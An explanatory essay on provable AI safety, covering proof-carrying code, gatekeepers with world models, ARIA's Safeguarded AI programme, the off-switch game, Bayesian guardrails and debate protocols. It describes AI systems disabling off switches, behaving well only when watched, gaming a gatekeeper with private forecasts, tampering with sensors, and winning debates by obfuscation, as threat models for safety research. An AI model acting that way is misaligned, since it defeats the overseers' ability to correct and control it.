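Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team followed on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now favours work likely to help AI safety within 6 to 18 months.

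Part of the reason is that a complete account of how a model works has proved difficult. In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that their methods gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single word or piece of a word. A dangerous plan could span thousands of words.

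The other part is urgency. Lindsey writes that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Claude models have also attacked real computer systems, and Anthropic needs to find out why. Its researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools. The monitors come with no proof, and Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

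## Can the system around an AI be proved safe?

Engineers can prove things about the software and machinery that an AI's output has to pass through, even if they can prove nothing about the network that produced it. Two proposals build on this. Tegmark and Omohundro want computers to run only code that comes with a proof of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues want to check what an AI does against a mathematical model of the world. The guarantee covers only what goes through the check, so its value depends heavily on how easily people can bypass the check.

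### Proofs from an untrusted author

Tegmark and Omohundro start from the premise that even a superintelligence "can't do what's provably impossible". It can't prove a false theorem, so someone who checks a proof doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it. Finding a proof can mean searching through exponentially many strings of symbols, but checking one can take time proportional to its length.

Necula's proof-carrying code shows how this works for programs. Suppose a computer runs a stranger's program only if it comes with a proof that it never reads outside a block of 100 memory cells, numbered 0 to 99. The stranger sends a loop that reads cell i, adds 1 to i, and repeats as long as i is below 100. The proof shows that i starts at 0, never goes down, and is below 100 whenever the program reads a cell. The computer works out from the program what the proof has to establish and checks each step,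 so nobody has to find out what the program is for or whether its author is honest. If the stranger changes the loop to repeat while i is at most 100, the proof fails, because the program would read cell 100.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this to the most powerful AI in three steps:

1. AI discovers useful knowledge and algorithms, as neural networks do now.
2. AI turns these into ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets requirements set by humans.
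3. A global industry standard makes powerful hardware and operating systems refuse any code that lacks such a proof.

Humans would write the proof checker and keep control of the requirements, with AI helping them notice what they had left out. They wouldn't need to understand the code or the proof. AI policy would resemble drug approval, where a company has to show that its product is safe, except that the hardware would enforce the decision automatically. Users couldn't talk such an AI into doing something its code provably can't do, and if someone stole and altered it, compliant hardware wouldn't run a dangerous copy.

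Tegmark and Omohundro think the neural networks behind chatbots are too messy to verify, so the finished system would generally not be a neural network. They argue that neural networks are unusually good at learning, but not at running what they have learned, so verified code that does the same job should be no slower. So far, researchers have extracted such code only from tiny networks. An AI could also write down its own knowledge as code, but Tegmark and Omohundro worry that only an AI with human-level general intelligence could do this fully, and by then it might be too late.

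### Hardware that refuses

The third step needs devices that check a condition before they act, which Tegmark and Omohundro call provable contracts. For example, a chip could run only while it receives a steady supply of digital tokens that soon expire. A regulator could then stop issuing the tokens to shut down every AI that depended on them. Other chips could stop working after a set date or outside a permitted area.

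Tegmark and Omohundro would first protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. They don't want a small group of people to control these, because an AI might persuade, bribe or blackmail those people, and they don't want an AI in control either. They would therefore build the rules for controlling them into the hardware, along with rules for making changes, such as a voting procedure.

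Much of this did not exist in 2023, so the paper ends with 13 challenge problems. Six are about better tools, including automated verification and interpretability, benchmarks for both, and ways to verify probabilistic and quantum programs. One is about protecting laws and institutions from manipulation. Most of the others involve physical devices, where proofs are harder to trust.

In one published attack on a chip, the attacker hides a capacitor, a part that stores electric charge. The capacitor charges when a program uses a rare instruction and eventually opens a backdoor. A correct proof about the chip's original design could miss this, because that design has no such capacitor. Sensors are another weak point. A chip that works only in one country must detect its location, so its guarantee depends on the location signal being genuine. A device can erase its secret keys when it detects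 tampering, but then anyone who wants to disable it only has to tamper with it.

### The "only path" argument

The paper's subtitle calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". The argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, and Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if no proof of its safety exists, there must be some way to make it unsafe, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find. A system might also be safe without anyone having the proof, but people would then have to rely on evidence, which a hostile AI could fake.

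This shows less than the subtitle claims, because a flaw can exist and still be practically impossible to find. Tegmark and Omohundro's own hardware would check digital signatures. For ordinary signature schemes, some string of digits would always pass as a forgery, so nobody can prove that forgery is impossible. But an attacker who had to guess a 256-bit string would face about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. As with Rabin's encryption system, any proof that finding a forgery takes far too long depends on the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. The plan therefore relies partly on the kind of well-supported belief that the argument is meant to rule out.

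The argument also doesn't show that the plan would work. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that when Meta gave researchers access to a language model, someone leaked the weights within a week. They take this as a reason to build the controls into hardware. But that would work only if nearly every machine that could run a dangerous AI had the controls, including those made before the standard existed and those made by countries that reject it.

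The case for starting with the easier parts, such as secure logins, is stronger, because a proof there would be useful even if the larger plan fails.

### A gatekeeper with a model of the world

Proof-carrying code is well suited to rules about what a program does inside a computer. Guaranteed safe AI, the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues, is also meant to cover what happens outside the computer, so it needs a world model. The safety specification states which effects of the AI's actions are acceptable, and the verifier provides a proof or another quantitative guarantee that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification.

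Formally, the specification ψ assigns a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability of harm, to a policy π and a world model m. The verifier V computes or estimates this number:

V(π, m) ≈ ψ(π, m)

The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's answer falls within a permitted range, such as below one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues want a specification that an AI can satisfy completely. An AI that has to keep a risk below one in a million can stop once it reaches that level, but one that has to make the risk as small as possible may go to extremes.

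The verifier can check a whole policy before release, but this again runs into the difficulty of proving things about large networks. It can instead check each action just before the AI takes it. The AI can then remain a black box, because the calculation needs only the action and the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the world model may be much simpler than the AI being checked, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

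Each component can be weaker or stronger, and they rank the options on three separate ladders:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned source of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
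| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests based on templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical rules in which neural networks define some concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the AI's responses |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world | Rules that AI writes and humans audit part by part | The same, also using the AI's internal states |
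| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for humans to read |

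The top level of the first ladder has no world model, so a specification at that level makes no assumptions about the outside world. That may be possible for a sensor, but not for a system that deals with people. Designers can mix levels within one system. They can also account for people without predicting their behavior, by listing the things each person might do and requiring the system to be safe whichever one they do.

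A strong verifier can't make up for a weak world model, because a level 9 proof that uses a black-box simulator applies only to the simulator, not to the real world.

### A dam with a gatekeeper

Suppose an AI decides each morning how much water to keep behind a dam. Keeping more water earns more money from electricity, but in a storm the dam could overflow and flood the valley. The specification allows at most a 0.1% chance of overflow on any one day. In the world model, the chance of a storm is 1% a day, and the dam overflows only in a storm.

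| Water level | Daily income | Chance of overflow in a storm | Daily risk if storms have a 1% chance | Daily risk if storms have a 3% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (fallback) | £50,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Medium | £80,000 | 3% | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| High | £90,000 | 5% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Very high | £100,000 | 20% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

If the AI proposes the very high level, the verifier multiplies 1% by 20% and gets 0.2%, which is over the limit, so the gatekeeper rejects the proposal and uses the low level instead. If the AI proposes the high level, the verifier gets 0.05% and the gatekeeper allows it. Neither calculation uses the AI's reasons for its proposal.

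Now suppose the real chance of a storm is 3%. The verifier still gets 0.05% for the high level, but the true risk is 0.15%. The proof is correct about the model, and the dam is over the limit. If the model underestimates the probability of harm by at most d, then:

true probability of harm ≤ modelled probability of harm + d

For the high level, d is 0.1%, as large as the limit itself.

The designers can guard against this by using a range of models. If they say only that the chance of a storm is between 1% and 3%, the verifier must assume 3%, and the medium level is the highest that passes. If the range goes up to 10%, only the low level passes, with a risk exactly at the limit. A real dam would also need a far stricter daily limit, because a risk of 0.1% a day adds up to a 31% chance of at least one overflow in a year.

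The problem is worse if the AI has information that the model lacks. An AI that could foresee storms and was trying to cause a flood could propose the high level only on days when a storm was coming. The true risk on those days is 5%, which is 50 times the limit, but the verifier would still calculate 0.05%. Even using the range from 1% to 3% would not help. The model therefore has to be right about the particular actions the AI chooses, not just on average, so the gatekeeper needs either forecasts at least as good as the AI's or a model that allows for the AI knowing more.

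Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong, and switching to a trusted backup if they appear. For the dam, one such sign would be three or more storms in 30 days, which has only a 0.3% chance of happening if the daily chance of a storm is 1%. But even if the daily chance is really 3%, this happens in only about 6% of 30-day periods, so the monitor could easily take a year to raise the alarm. The backup also has to suit the situation, since switching off a self-driving car's controller on a motorway would not make the car safe.

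### ARIA's programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding an attempt to build such systems through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The programme's page lists a budget of £59 million.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the original plan as the programme's director. It had three technical areas, each meant to answer an objection:

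- **Scaffolding** would answer the claim that nobody can specify safety in the real world. It would produce languages and software for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs.
- **Machine learning** would answer the claim that provably safe AI can't compete. It would train a controller with proven limits on its risk, and show in simulation that it outperforms controllers without them.
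- **Applications** would answer the claim that nobody would use such AI. Teams would put gatekeepers to work on tasks such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials.

The machine-learning area aimed for verifiers at levels 7 to 9, so its lowest target was one step short of a strong guarantee.

Dalrymple hoped a successful demonstration would change how countries and companies compete. He thought they might agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, if such systems could protect humanity from rogue AI within 15 years and meanwhile yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. The 5% threshold is a condition in a simple game-theoretic model, and nobody has measured it.

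Some of the plan went ahead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 funded projects in theory alone, which together are meant to produce one dissertation-length definition of the new languages. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) announced £14.2 million for teams to build the software and its user interfaces. Nine teams began work on applications in 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

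ARIA then cancelled the machine-learning area, for which it had set aside £18 million. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had advanced faster than expected, so ordinary models would probably soon have many of the abilities the area was meant to develop. Dalrymple had thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected. The money went to the scaffolding, which ARIA now calls tooling.

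ARIA also changed the applications, dropping its next planned call for projects on physical systems, such as power grids, and turning to cybersecurity. It had hoped to show that a gatekeeper was a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. But ARIA says rapid progress disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A proof about a gatekeeper doesn't protect anyone from people who can use the same AI without one.

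Nora Ammann has since become director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new thesis, appeared in May 2026. It acknowledges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and aims to make society more resilient instead. Large teams of AI agents would write software and prove it correct, while people would concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions.

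The new plan has a good precedent in HACMS, an earlier American military research programme in which formally verified components withstood prolonged attacks by expert testers, even on a manned helicopter. But the effort needed to write proofs has usually grown quickly with the size of a system, and Ammann is betting that AI will change this. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall for connections between facilities such as power stations and water systems.

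In its 2026 call for proposals, ARIA offered each team that would build verified components £2.5 million to £3.5 million, and a team that would attack those components £2 million to £3 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). The builders work in eight-week sprints. ARIA has since chosen eight projects, which share £22 million. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents.

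One of the older application teams works on pharmaceutical supply chains. It has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and picked out promising uses. ARIA says the team is now building and testing AI tools with industrial partners, but gives no performance figures.

The new plan is more practical than the old one, and much closer to the easily specified problems that Tegmark and Omohundro recommended in 2023. A verified firewall would help against any attacker, including an AI that never passes through a gatekeeper. But it would limit only some of the ways an AI can do harm. The original gatekeeper was meant to show that the AI itself is safe to use, and a firewall wouldn't do that.

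### What refusing unproved actions costs

A gatekeeper rejects any action it can't prove safe, including some that are safe. In the dam example, the income lost this way comes entirely from the designers' uncertainty about the chance of a storm. If that chance is really 1%, the high level meets the specification. The same dam then earns £90,000 a day if its designers know the chance is 1%, £80,000 if they can say only that it is between 1% and 3%, and £50,000 if their range goes up to 10%.

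There is little evidence about how much performance is lost to safety in practice. ARIA cancelled the area that included the controller that was supposed to outperform uncertified controllers. Under the 2024 plan, a backup policy would give up some performance in exchange for safety in a wider range of situations. The average loss depends on how often the system uses the backup. If the gatekeeper switched the dam from the high level to the low one on one day in ten, average income would fall from £90,000 to £86,000.

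Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, by which they mean speed. Verified code need not run more slowly than the network it replaces, and a computer can keep a record of the programs it has already checked. Neither point helps when a useful action has no proof of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers could reuse specifications and verification tools, so each new system would cost less to verify. Reuse would not change which actions the gatekeeper blocks.

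The loss would be greatest for a general assistant. A dam can fall back on keeping its water low and still earn half its maximum income, but an assistant's obvious fallback is to refuse to answer. If its designers can't put a limit on what people might do with an answer, the gatekeeper must block nearly every reply, and customers will go to a competitor that doesn't use one.

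## Can a training method come with a safety theorem?

The best-known safety theorems about training methods describe an idealised agent, such as one that reasons perfectly about probabilities or plays a game as well as possible. Developers can train a model on the same problem, but the guarantee applies to the model only if training brings it close enough to the ideal agent.

### A robot with an off switch

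Russell's "desired theorem" concerned assistance games, in which a human and a robot share one payoff but only the human knows what it is. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, analysed a very small case to find when a robot would leave its own off switch working. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable the switch because, as Russell has put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

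The robot in their game has three options. It can take an action at once without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +4 to the human with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Its expected payoffs are:

- act at once: 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4
- switch itself off: 0
- wait for the human: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4

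Waiting is best because the human blocks the action exactly when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, whatever the robot believes. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, because the human's decision provides information about the payoff. A switch that tripped at random would provide no such information, so the robot would have no reason to keep it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) puts the same uncertainty into a standard form, in which chance first draws the action's value and only the human sees it.

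Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 2.4 − 4.4e, so this robot still waits unless the human is wrong more than 45% of the time. That threshold falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, it expects 3.91 from acting and 3.96 − 4.01e from waiting, so it will bypass any human who is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time.

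Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also worked out the gain from waiting when the robot's belief about the value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²s − |μ|c

Here s measures how steeply the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and c is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot waits if Δ is positive, so it needs to be quite uncertain or to have a human whose choices track the value closely. Sometimes it should not wait. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. The worry is that a very confident superintelligence could deny every adult an off switch for the same reason.

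The theorem also gives no protection if the robot's prior, its belief before it observes the human, is badly wrong. Suppose the action is really worth −5 but the robot is certain it is worth +4. Then even a tiny chance of human error is enough to make the robot act at once, without letting the human, who knows better, object.

Another assumption is that the human is the robot's only source of information about the payoff. If the robot could disable the switch, learn the payoff by itself and then decide, its expected payoff would be 2.4, compared with 2.18 if it deferred to a human who is wrong 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Designers also can't simply make the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because that makes it less useful, and more so when it has more actions to choose from.

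### The worst plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem about a guardrail that works like the gatekeeper of Dalrymple and colleagues, except that it learns its world model from data. They make no assumption about the agent's goals.

The guardrail keeps a list of theories about the world. Each starts with a prior weight, and the weight rises if the theory predicts the data better than its rivals do. Suppose three theories remain, and the agent proposes an action:

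| Theory | Weight | Chance that the action does harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% |
| B | 25% | 4% |
| C | 5% | 60% |

The weighted average is 4.7%, but if C is true, the real risk is 60%. The guardrail therefore uses the highest estimate from any plausible theory. A theory is plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all more likely theories. C has 5% of that combined weight, so if α is 4%, C is included and the guardrail uses 60%. If α is 10%, C is excluded and the guardrail uses 4%.

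Bengio and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step:

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance under any plausible theory

as long as α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory)

Misleading data can lower the true theory's weight for a while. But with probability at least 1 − δ, that weight never falls below δ times its prior value, which is more than α. Because all the weights add up to 1, a weight of α is always enough for a theory to count as plausible, so the true theory stays among the plausible ones.

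The true theory therefore has to be on the list from the start, which is hard to ensure if the theories describe the whole world. The share α may also have to be very small. With 1,000 equally likely theories and 95% confidence, it must be below 0.005%, so a theory that the data have almost ruled out can still block an action. Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler bound for independent observations from one unchanging source, but it holds only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't specify how much. An agent's observations also depend on its earlier actions, so they are rarely independent.

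Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game with ten actions and 1,024 possible rules for the rewards. The game exploded if a reward was too high, to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the plain weighted average. Even a guardrail given the true rule allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per step, since a 10% risk on each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. These results are weak support for the cautious method, and the game is far simpler than any real setting.

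The method is more attractive when an agent might tamper with the evidence. One theory might be that the data record harm when harm happens, and another that they record harm when the sensor reports it. The two make identical predictions until somebody interferes with the sensor, so no amount of untampered data can distinguish them. An average over the theories might favour the wrong one, but a sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps both and can block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

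In 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing Scientist AI. This system is meant to explain observations and answer questions with honest probabilities instead of pursuing goals, and it could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. The British government's AI Security Institute has since chosen it as one of 60 alignment projects to fund, out of more than 800 applications, and describes it as safe by design and still under development. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues had listed six open problems, including how to keep the guardrail from blocking too much, how to turn ordinary language about harm into probabilities, and how to calculate the weights at all. They expect to train neural networks to approximate the weights, but the theorem doesn't cover the networks' errors.

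### Debate as a training game

Training usually requires somebody to judge the model's answers, which is hard when the answers are too complicated for people to check. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training two AIs to debate an answer in front of a human judge, who rewards the winner.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that if two AI debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle questions whose full solutions would be far too long to check. Suppose one AI presents the result of a calculation with a million steps, and the other disputes it. The first AI states the calculation's result at the halfway point. The second picks the half that it thinks contains the mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds only one step is left, which the judge can check by hand.

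No real debater plays perfectly. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving recalled experiments by Beth Barnes at OpenAI in which people debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that contained a mistake neither side could find. The honest debater could only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

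*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscation with an example about prime numbers. Take a very large number that is the product of two different primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors can be impractically slow. A dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the numbers from 2 to its square root into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these ten claims is false but can only guess which, and has to guess again each time the dishonest debater splits the chosen range.

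Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the mistake:

1. A prover splits its claim into a few subclaims.
2. An estimator gives probabilities that the subclaims are true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim, argues that its probability is too high or too low, and splits it in turn.
4. In the last round, a human judges what is left.

The prover earns points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, so it no longer gains from an argument that confuses both sides. In the prime-number example, the estimator can give each range a one-in-ten chance of containing the factor. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it will probably pick a range without it, where the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover splits that range into ten as well, the error falls to 0.01.

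This works only for arguments that don't depend too much on any one subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this dependence with a number ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. When two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a critic must refute a quarter of those positive studies to overturn the majority, and ρ is 4. When 50 out of 99 studies find that it works, refuting one is enough, and ρ is 50. Long mathematical proofs are also fragile, since one wrong step ruins them. The protocol stays safe by rejecting fragile arguments, even correct ones, which makes it less useful.

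"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest prover with a stable argument can always win if it can answer all its own subclaims, and that for any dishonest prover, some estimator can beat it on average without vastly more computation. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of its authors found and fixed the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improved the result with simpler rules. The second debater can win by showing that an argument is too fragile, and otherwise picks a subclaim to challenge. If the first debater falsely claims that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a conclusion, at least a quarter of the papers it counts as support do not support it. One random check therefore exposes the lie with probability at least 1/4. With ten levels of subclaims, the minimum chance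 is 1/4¹⁰, or about one in a million. By comparison, checking everything could mean going through 99¹⁰ claims, or about 10²⁰, if each level has 99 papers.

Under the new rules, the guarantee holds for every question rather than only on average, and each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on such problems if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions.

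All of these theorems assume that the judge answers correctly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a debater can mislead the judge by how it presents true evidence. Developers who need millions of debates would also have to use AI judges for most of them, and the finding of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is discouraging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more hopeful about weak judges, but cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four kinds of oversight. Debate worked best in that study, but all four worked less well as the supervised AI became stronger.

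### What gradient descent finds

Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights during training, may never reach the best possible behaviour. Even if it does, several kinds of behaviour may score equally well in training, and a theorem about the best score won't show which one the network learns.

If developers watch all of the training on the off-switch game, a robot that always waits for the human and a robot that waits only when watched both get an average payoff of 2.4. After release, the second robot acts at once when it is alone. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* describes the general danger that a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in a different setting. This example fits Sutskever's suggestion that alignment may be largely a generalization problem. The off-switch theorem doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes that the robot already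 aims at the human's good, which is what the training was supposed to achieve.

The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues is less exposed to this problem. Its bound holds whatever the agent's goals are, so only the risk estimator has to match the ideal, and developers can test the estimator separately. But like the dam's gatekeeper, the estimator has to be right about the particular actions the agent chooses. If it wrongly passes one dangerous action in 10,000, an agent that can try a million variations of a dangerous action will find about 100 that get through. Bengio and colleagues also list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the estimator.

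Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a partial check on training for debate. A prover that often gives wrong answers can't keep its average payoff above a known threshold, so developers can look at the payoff to see whether training has worked. This is true only against a good estimator, because a prover can do very well by lying to a bad one. Irving told 80,000 Hours about a similar problem in the board game Go, where a program trained against one weak opponent learns moves that beat only that opponent and then loses badly to strong players.

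The theorem also requires extremely precise training. Suppose ρ is 4, there are ten levels of subclaims, and the developers want correct answers to at least 95% of questions. By the formula of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters' payoffs must then be within about one part in 420 million of the best they could get. For all but a similarly tiny share of questions, the prover also needs stable arguments that it can fully answer. Under the same formula, the estimator could need more than 10¹⁷ queries to the prover. These are worst-case bounds, and real training might manage with far less, but then the system's safety would not come from the theorem.

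Getting 95% of questions right would not be enough for the company with the assistant either, since the remaining 5% could include every question about pathogens. Li and colleagues' protocol avoids averaging over questions, but it still needs debaters that have learned to play it properly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that, for this kind of reason, research on overseeing stronger AI systems should centre on learning.

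### From Sequent to Resolution

In 2026 Irving, formerly chief scientist at UK AISI, co-founded a nonprofit called Sequent to work on such gaps. The other founders came from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory (a mathematical account of how models learn) to alignment. Two weeks after the launch they renamed it Resolution because a formal verification startup was already using the name Sequent, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of its first grant is certain and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs.

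In its founding statement, Resolution argues that the AI companies' experiments are unlikely to give anyone confidence before superintelligence exists. It calls most of their methods reactive, meaning they may work but give little insight into when they will fail. All the evidence so far comes from weaker systems, mostly in situations the companies control. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind, had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

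The interviewer, Tom Reed, replied that much more capable models should generalize better than that. Irving accepted that they might, but didn't think anyone should rely on it. He also said that the companies' mixture of training and monitoring could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. That criticism seems fair. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was sympathetic. He wrote in *Import AI 461* that better alignment techniques are needed before AI systems start building large parts of their successors, and that organisations like Sequent improve the odds.

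Resolution would ideally like a proof that a superintelligence is safe before anyone builds it, but expects to "settle well short of this ideal". It aims instead for asymptotic guarantees, which would show that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level given enough data and training time. Such guarantees exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution wants to prove guarantees under stated assumptions about training, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible, rather than prove any for neural networks themselves.

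An asymptotic guarantee can be correct but require too much data to be useful. If the failure rate falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, each tenfold reduction takes 100 times as much data. And if the assumptions hold only roughly, the theorem doesn't give a failure rate for the real system. Resolution acknowledges these limits and describes its future theories and proofs as "toy". It plans to pursue several lines of research at once, including debate, learning theory and heuristic arguments, in the hope that one can fill gaps in another. For example, Resolution says debate is useless unless ordinary training can reach the safe outcomes that debate theorems describe, and learning theory might show whether it can.

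Irving says nobody can yet prove that this kind of oversight would work, even in a toy model of a superintelligence that relies on hunches, as people do. The debate theorems don't cover that case, because they require the prover to break its reasoning into subclaims that it can answer. A superintelligence might know that something is true without being able to break its reasoning down in this way.

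Resolution also hopes to find and publicise reasons why alignment methods fail, which may be the more achievable goal. It wants to stay independent of the AI companies partly because it "might need to yell". Barnes found the obfuscated arguments problem with human debaters years before anyone had a partial solution. A company that relied on the 2018 theorem in the meantime would have trusted a guarantee that did not hold for its debaters.

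## Can safety be written down as a specification of the real world?

Engineers can write exact safety requirements for some machines, but so far nobody can define harm to people in general that precisely. Sceptics of provable safety think this limit is permanent, or close to it, because a proof shows only that one formula follows from others, not that the formulas describe the physical world. Somebody has to find out by measurement and judgement whether they accurately describe a particular virus, river or crowd.

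Andrew Dickson developed this argument in 2024, in a critique of Tegmark and Omohundro and of Dalrymple and colleagues. His first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Before the landing, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to prove that the lander's software would not fail because of bugs in its own code. The proof did not cover the descent itself or the effects of a broken transistor. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, flawless software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

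### Dickson's critique and Omohundro's replies

Dickson makes five claims about what formal verification can do against major AI threats in the near term:

1. Guarantees about the physical world will cover only rough approximations of it, over short periods.
2. Most of the threats that people worry about are too complex to model.
3. Even with a good model, nobody could collect the detailed data about the starting conditions that a proof would need.
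4. AI won't help much with the modelling until it is superintelligent, and by then it will be too late.
5. A proof about a physical machine is hard to check, because somebody has to confirm that the machine is the one the proof describes.

Steve Omohundro replied in the comments that the world has about five million bridges and that some have stood for centuries, which he didn't consider a rough approximation over a short period. Engineers have rules for building bridges, he wrote, and software could prove that a new design follows them. Another commenter objected that the rules are written for designers who want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could obey every rule and look for a weakness that the rules don't cover. Omohundro accepted that today's engineering practices probably wouldn't hold up against a powerful adversary, and said this was why stronger proofs were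 needed. But a proof that a design follows the rules can't make up for weaknesses in the rules, and nobody has yet written bridge-building rules that a hostile designer couldn't get around.

Deciding how detailed a model should be is also hard. In 2024 a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. Omohundro saw this as the kind of disaster that provable engineering should prevent. A commenter replied that on a circuit diagram the power supply never fails, so a proof at that level would be easy but useless, while a proof at the level of basic physics would be impossible. Somebody has to pick a level in between and list the failures to allow for. Omohundro answered that engineers can't prevent every physical failure but can put a limit on its probability and design systems that contain the damage.

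He and his critics also argued about physics. Omohundro pointed out that the known laws of physics appear to cover everything in ordinary life. His critics replied that nobody can calculate the behaviour of a living cell, let alone a brain, from those laws. He had a good answer to part of this, which is that a proof doesn't always need a simulation. Take a weight that bounces on a spring without friction. If its energy is E and the stiffness of the spring is k, the distance x from the resting point always satisfies

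|x| ≤ √(2E/k)

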